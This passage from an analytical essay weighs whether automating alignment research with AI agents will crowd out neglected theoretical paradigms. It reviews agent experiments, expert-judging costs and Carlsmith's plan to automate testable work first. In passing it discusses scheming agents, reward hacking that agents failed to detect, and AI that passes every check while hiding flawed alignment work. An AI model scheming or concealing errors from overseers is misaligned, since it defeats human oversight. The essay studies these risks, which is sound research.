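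Both agents began with their most ambitious and original idea, tried it on small or artificial datasets, and dropped it when the results were poor. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few of its model's internal signals and, when they didn't work, concluded that no such signal would. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

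This result is discouraging for those who hope that agents will give unpopular ideas a fair chance. An agent that can easily switch to an unusual idea can also easily abandon it after an afternoon of poor results. A human researcher who has spent two years on an idea has a strong reason to check whether the experiment, rather than the idea, was at fault. Du and Chung's supervisor may have helped because it kept agents on their chosen projects.

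The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it mixed the fatal objections with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think such reviews might be good enough to train better researchers, but they can't tell because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate.

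Agents using the same model in the August alignment study did better than the best human ideas. The tasks differed in many ways, but the automatic score probably explains much of the difference in results. An agent that gives up on an idea too early can see its mistake on a leaderboard when another agent makes the idea work, but it gets no such correction without one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the work and had each spent months on their own answer. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. The failure was no great surprise, since twelve of the collaborators had given the agents a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance before the experiment.

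Both questions also belong to the empirical approach. An agent working on the tiling problem would have had fewer papers to read and no experiment to run, so there is little reason to expect better judgement from it. But it could have tested some of its steps with a proof checker, which neither of these agents could do.

### Using a model to reach unusual ideas

*Cyborgism* (2023), an older proposal by Nicholas Kees and a researcher who writes as janus, does not ask agents for judgement at all. It argues that people should use language models to extend their own thinking and make every decision about research direction themselves.

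It recommends base models, which have learned only to continue text, over chatbots, which have been trained further to be helpful. Base models wander, contradict themselves and accept absurd premises, all of which are defects in a product. But their variety helps someone who wants one excellent idea and can ignore the rest, and further training tends to remove that variety, as Bisht and colleagues also suspect.

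janus describes the method in an appendix. A program called Loom shows several continuations of the same text as branches of a tree. janus generates anything from a handful to a hundred, picks one, and branches again, usually within a paragraph. The starting text might be a story or an imaginary discussion among alignment researchers, with the concept under study built into it. janus writes very little and steers mainly by choosing.

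In one documented case, janus used a language model for conceptual alignment work, with a person setting the question throughout. janus credits the model with exploring new framings, naming useful abstractions and suggesting ideas that a collaborator would propose days or months later. Long experience with GPT-3 also led janus to view language models as simulators, which can imitate many different characters without being any of them. This view is a real conceptual contribution, though janus says the model didn't help much with writing it up.

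The evidence is thin, as *Cyborgism* admits. Much of it is anecdotal, and janus says that GPT-3 was too weak to be massively helpful for alignment research directly. Some of the output also sounds less strange than the method suggests. janus praises the model's ability to write proposals in the style of Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, which is what one would expect if the inheritance argument is right.

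It is hard to tell whether a strange idea is good. The operator picks whatever seems insightful at each branch, perhaps hundreds of times. This optimises the text for one person's approval, and it has the same weakness Bowkis and colleagues describe. The final text will be very convincing to the person who steered it, whether or not it is right.

The value of picking from many ideas depends on the judge in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the judge's ratings follow another, with a correlation of $r$ between rating and quality. If the judge picks the top-rated of $n$ ideas, its expected quality above the average is

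$$r \, \sigma \, m_n$$

where $m_n$ is how far, in standard deviations, the best of $n$ random draws lies above the mean on average. That is about 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.2 for 1,000.

A perfect judge picking from 100 ideas gets one that is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean. If the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with the ideas' true quality, the pick is only 0.5 better. Giving that judge 1,000 ideas raises this to about 0.65, while doubling the correlation to 0.4 with 100 ideas raises it to 1.0. So when judgement is poor, improving it helps much more than adding ideas. If judges dislike unfamiliar work for bad reasons, the correlation for neglected paradigms could be close to zero, and generating more ideas would then achieve almost nothing.

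### Paying for judgement

The cost of judging can easily exceed the cost of generating ideas. As an illustration, suppose a funder buys 1,000 hours of agents' time at $22 an hour, the price in Anthropic's April experiment, and gets 200 proposals in a neglected paradigm. The agents cost $22,000. If an expert needs four hours to judge each proposal and charges an assumed $150 an hour, the judging costs

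$$200 \times 4 \times \$150 = \$120{,}000$$

which is 85% of the total. Doubling the number of agents would double the number of proposals and add another $120,000 of reading.

Hiring people to write the proposals would still cost far more. If a researcher needed 40 hours for each at the same rate, the writing would cost $1.2 million and the whole exercise $1.32 million, about nine times as much as with agents. Even if the agents were free, the exercise would be only eleven times cheaper than with human writers, because the judging would cost the same.

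Judging a proposal may take longer than four hours. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading took experts days, which is why they studied only two papers. At two working days per proposal, the judging would cost $480,000. Formal work should take much less time to judge. If a computer checks the proofs and an expert spends one hour on the definitions and the theorem statement, the cost would fall to $30,000.

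A funder could also have the expert skim each proposal for fifteen minutes and read only the best forty properly. That would cost $31,500, but the skim would favour proposals that look sensible at first glance, which are likely to be the familiar ones. An AI reviewer could skim them for less, but it would carry the same risk, and there isn't much evidence yet that it can tell good research from bad.

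The main constraint may be experts' time rather than money. Reading the 200 proposals would take them 800 hours, and Arb Research's catalogue names eight people in agent foundations. If those eight shared the work equally, each would spend 100 hours on it, or two and a half full-time weeks away from their own research. A funder with ten times the budget could buy 2,000 proposals, but the same eight people would need about six months of full-time work to read them.

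## The proposal to automate measurable research first

If judging theoretical work takes so much of a few experts' time, it may make sense to postpone most of that work. Agents would first do the alignment research that people can test, and people would use the results to learn how far to trust agents with the rest. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sets out a detailed version of this plan. The plan's effect on neglected paradigms would depend largely on how people use the time and money that agents save.

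### Testable work first, conceptual work later

Carlsmith wants developers to aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every kind of thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), because an aligned superintelligence could do the research itself. Once built, the MVP could do much of the remaining work far faster than people could.

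He sorts research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement has improved, such as the rate at which a model gives in to a user who is wrong. "Normal science" has no single number to improve, but an experiment can contradict a hypothesis and mathematicians can check a proof. Most experiments on language models are normal science. In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. His examples include philosophy, forecasting the distant future, and theories of what an agent is.

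Carlsmith classifies research by whether its results can be checked, not by how creative it is. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test its predictions. The tiling problem belongs partly to each category because it needs both proofs and definitions.

Agents should manage testable research sooner than conceptual research, since people can see when the agents get it wrong. Carlsmith also claims that the testable research can then help people judge conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory unaided, reach the same results by working with the model. Researchers could compare different forms of AI help this way, such as having two models argue opposite sides.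 They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which forms of help let people find them. The form that worked best would be a reasonable choice for judging conceptual work such as a new definition of trust.

People could also study the agent instead of its output. If an AI trained on easy problems does careful work on harder ones that people can still check, that is some evidence of how it will behave on problems they can't check. Carlsmith accepts that tests like this are harder to run in subjects like philosophy, where people agree less about the right answers. Those subjects are also the most similar to conceptual alignment research.

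The plan depends on three demanding conditions. People must be able to evaluate the agents' research well enough, including the parts that no experiment or proof can settle. The agents must not be scheming, or people must find ways to get good work out of them even if they are. Developers must also supply enough computing power, staff, data and time, which probably means holding back the development of more capable AI. Carlsmith thinks the plan could plausibly fail on any of these.

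Two of the conditions especially disadvantage neglected paradigms. Carlsmith says that alignment as a whole has few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and agent foundations has far fewer of both. He is also more hopeful about getting testable work than conceptual work out of a scheming AI, because people can check the testable work. So if the agents turned out to be schemers, developers might use them for experiments and never move on to theory.

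He declines to say how a field should divide its effort in the meantime. He assumes that safe superintelligence will require much more conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't. His plan therefore gives funders no reason to abandon theory, though it doesn't ensure that they will keep funding it.

### What agents have worked on so far

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), published a month before Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, describes an agent that repairs one safety failure at a time. The agent starts from a single example of bad behaviour, such as a model dropping a correct answer when the user objects, and guesses what kind of question triggers it. Each new guess differs from an earlier one in at most two ways. For each guess, the agent generates 20 questions that should trigger the failure and 20 similar but harmless ones. Another agent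 fine-tunes the model on a mixture of these questions and ordinary training data, then adjusts the mixture based on the results.

The goal was to get the failure rate below 5% with almost no loss of general ability and as little needless caution as possible on the harmless questions. On an outside test of sycophancy, the rate fell from 68% to 42%. A3 had less freedom than later agents because Zhang and colleagues fixed the main training method in advance. It could search over questions, mixtures and training settings, but it couldn't take a different approach to the problem.

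| Task | Who set it | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sycophancy, political bias and layered jailbreaks | Zhang and colleagues | Failure rate, needless caution, general ability |
| Train a strong model on a weak model's labels | Wen and colleagues | Performance gap recovered |
| Reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time | Chen and colleagues | Share of the gap closed on benchmarks |
| Reduce all ten together, in larger models | Chen and colleagues | Ratings from automated audits |
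| Answer two open questions, on model personas and on unfamiliar data | Kirgis and colleagues | None; human experts graded the papers |

The only unscored questions in the table were the ones the agents failed on, and they came from outside Anthropic. They were also about machine learning, and only the one on personas came close to alignment. Nearly all the successes are number-go-up work, the easiest part of what Carlsmith wants to automate first. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested still seem unable to do normal science, where somebody has to decide whether an experiment was worth running and what it means, though newer models may do better.

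*Aligning Autoresearch*, published in October 2026, examines work that falls somewhere in between, in which people direct research agents that create benchmarks. It finds that people still play a pivotal role, above all in coming up with ideas. One product of the research was HackBench, a benchmark on which current agents couldn't locate reward hacking well enough.

All three Anthropic teams released their code, so someone with a budget for agents can start on sycophancy almost immediately. To work on the tiling problem, they would have to build the whole setup themselves.

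### Where the saved time goes

Wen and colleagues argue that the time researchers spend on well-specified problems is time taken from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement more. If agents took over the well-specified problems, researchers could turn to the riskier work. If they did, automating the dominant approach would help the neglected ones even if agents never worked on them.

This is still only a prediction. Wen and colleagues give no figures on how people used the time they saved. Chen and colleagues report that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model use, versus the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, but they don't track how the savings were used. The counts of staff and papers by Arb Research and Silva stop at 2025, before any of these systems appeared, so they can't show a shift either.

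The little evidence available points towards more scored work. Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on the April experiment, which had one scored problem, and then on the August study, which had ten. Joe Benton worked on both A3 and the April experiment. This is weak evidence, because building research agents is presumably their job, and anyone who moved to a vague and risky idea in April would probably have nothing to publish yet.

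Wen and colleagues also say that the main bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. People have to do this work, and it could easily use up all the time that agents save. The work also belongs entirely to the empirical approach.

Checking the agents' output takes time too. At an hour per paper, one person would need about 40 full-time weeks to read the August agents' 1,601 short papers. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates that 10,000 agents working continuously would produce around a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read about 100 million words in that time. No alignment project is close to that size, but the estimate shows how supervision could take up researchers' time instead of freeing it.

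Whether automation frees researchers to change subjects depends largely on whether agents replace them or make them more productive. If agents can run the experiments with hardly any help, a researcher adds little by staying, and so gives up little by leaving for theory. If a researcher with agents gets ten times as much done as before, leaving means giving up ten times as much. In the small model from earlier, this second case raises *a*, the value of staying, which makes a move to a neglected subject harder to justify even if the switching cost *c* hasn't changed.

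### An invented field of 100 researchers

In a made-up example, a field has 85 empirical researchers and 15 theorists, each producing one unit of work a year. AI then multiplies an empirical researcher's output by 10 and a theorist's by 1.5.

| | Empirical output | Theoretical output | Theory's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 85 | 15 | 15% |
| With AI, nobody moves | 850 | 22.5 | 2.6% |
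| With AI, half the empirical researchers move to theory | 425 | 86.25 | 16.9% |

If no researchers switch areas, the field explores 50% more theory than it did before AI, but theory becomes a tiny share of its output. If half the empirical researchers move to theory, the share of the field working on theory rises from 15% to 57.5%, yet theory's share of output is barely higher than it was before AI. Someone who only counted papers would therefore hardly notice that so many researchers had moved.

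Let $t$ be the fraction of researchers who do theory. Theory's share of output is then

$$\frac{1.5\,t}{1.5\,t + 10\,(1-t)}$$

Just to keep the share at 15%, $t$ has to be about 0.54, so 39 of the 85 empirical researchers would have to move.

The chance that somebody finds a good definition of trust depends on the amount of theory, not its share, so 22.5 units are better than 15. But newcomers, reviewers and future language models learn what the field is about from its whole output, so a fall in theory's share to 2.6% could do real damage. AI could easily bring more exploration without giving theory a larger share of the work.

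Moving researchers to theory reduces total output by 41% compared with the case where everyone stays, although there is still five times as much empirical work as before AI. The table's figures hold only if the movers are as good at theory as the people already there, which the pivot penalty makes doubtful. If they were half as productive, theory's share would be 11.3%.

The result also depends heavily on the multiplier for theory. A theorist would gain a factor of 1.5 if agents took over a third of the job completely and the rest stayed as slow as before. OpenAI's models are proving hundreds of theorems, so a third may be too low. If agents took over four-fifths of the job, the factor would be 5, and theory's share would be 8.1% with nobody moving, still a fall of almost half.

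### How testable work could crowd out the rest

Lermen argues that automation favours research on AI capabilities over research on alignment, because capability gains are easier to score and verify. Alignment has conceptual questions that capability research doesn't, such as how to define corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). By the same reasoning, new research capacity within alignment would go to sycophancy and not to the tiling problem.

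Automating measurable research first need not hurt theoretical work. Agents mostly add new research capacity, and a funder who would never have paid for work on the tiling problem takes nothing away from it by paying for work on sycophancy. Theory would suffer if researchers and grants moved to the areas where agents work, for instance because theorists had to compete for money with projects that can show measurable progress every week.

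Chen and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They write that agents have "nothing to hill-climb against" when a failure has no benchmark. They suggest training a model to forecast which failures the next generation of AI will have, and building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into an automatic test. Both would widen the range of failures that agents can study, but by supplying more measurable faults in models, without changing the framing.

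Early success might also convince funders that other approaches are unnecessary. A funder who saw only the lopsided comparison on deception in Anthropic's summary of the August study could understandably conclude that alignment no longer needs many people. Carlsmith lists complacency among the risks of his plan and answers that human work still matters a great deal, especially in the lead-up to automation. He is right, but saying so reduces the risk only if funders listen.

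*Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes may leave little margin for error if the automation suddenly fails. Chen and colleagues give one reason progress might at least slow. Their agents could test an idea quickly, but harder failures may show up only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each trial took two days, five agents would need 60 days to test the roughly 150 methods that a team tried in up to 48 hours in August. A funder who had closed a theory programme because of the quick results would discover the slowdown too late, and its researchers would be hard to replace.

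Leaving the concepts until last is also a problem because experiments need concepts from the start. A3 trained models to present several opposing views on political topics without taking a side. Somebody had to decide that this is what neutrality means. Another person might think that a neutral answer should give more room to better-supported views, and would count some of A3's improvements as faults. A failure rate can't settle this disagreement, because each side would measure failure differently.

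*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that this will get worse when agents start proposing their own metrics, because a hidden flaw in a metric affects all the research that optimises against it. Hundreds of experiments might depend on a metric before anyone examines the concept behind it.

One advantage of waiting is that some of today's conceptual questions may become testable as models improve. Carlsmith points out that this has already happened to some questions about deceptive AI and oversight, which people could once only argue about. It seems less likely for the general form of the tiling problem, which concerns every sufficiently capable agent, including those people can't experiment on.

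### Whether new paradigms can wait

One reply to all these objections is that people may not need new paradigms before AI systems take over the research. They need AI that is competent and trustworthy enough to continue the work, and if alignment then requires a new framing, the AI can look for it. Carlsmith argues by analogy that developers wouldn't need to make much progress in physics to build an AI that can do physics. He agrees that building a safe superintelligence will take deep understanding, but he doesn't think humans need to have that understanding themselves.

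The reply is more plausible if alignment resembles fields that advance through many small improvements. Language models, for example, become more capable through better training data, optimisers and hardware, which engineers can mostly work on separately and then combine. Medicine often advances this way too. A careful combination of existing alignment techniques might be enough for a safe handover, even if none of them would work on a much more powerful system.

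Critics answer that these fields can progress through small improvements only because someone has already solved their central problem. Alignment may not have reached that point. Many current techniques assume that an AI is a neural network people can train further, or that it reasons in readable language, and neither might be true of a far more capable successor. People who don't understand what would still apply to such a system can't tell whether an AI's proposal for aligning it is sound or only looks sound.

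They also argue that a safe handover requires having most of the solution already. Before handing over the research, people would have to know that the AI's work is as good as it looks, and that the systems it builds, and the systems those build, will keep the right goals. The second requirement is very close to the tiling problem. On this view, carrying out the plan requires some of the theory that the plan postpones.

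The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can establish that an AI has good judgement when they can't check its alignment research directly. They might look at its forecasts, its record in other sciences, its honesty about its mistakes, and whatever interpretability reveals about its aims. If that is enough, people don't need to recognise the right paradigm themselves. Critics would say that an AI could do well on all of these and still produce alignment research with errors that nobody notices. Agents' results so far don't settle this, because every alignment task on which they clearly succeeded came with a score.

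Even if the reply is right, it is a poor argument for letting neglected paradigms shrink in the meantime. The AI systems that take over the research will have learned from whatever alignment research exists by then, and if nearly all of it is empirical, they will have little else to build on. Moving all the agent foundations researchers to experiments would also add little to the empirical work, because there are so few of them.
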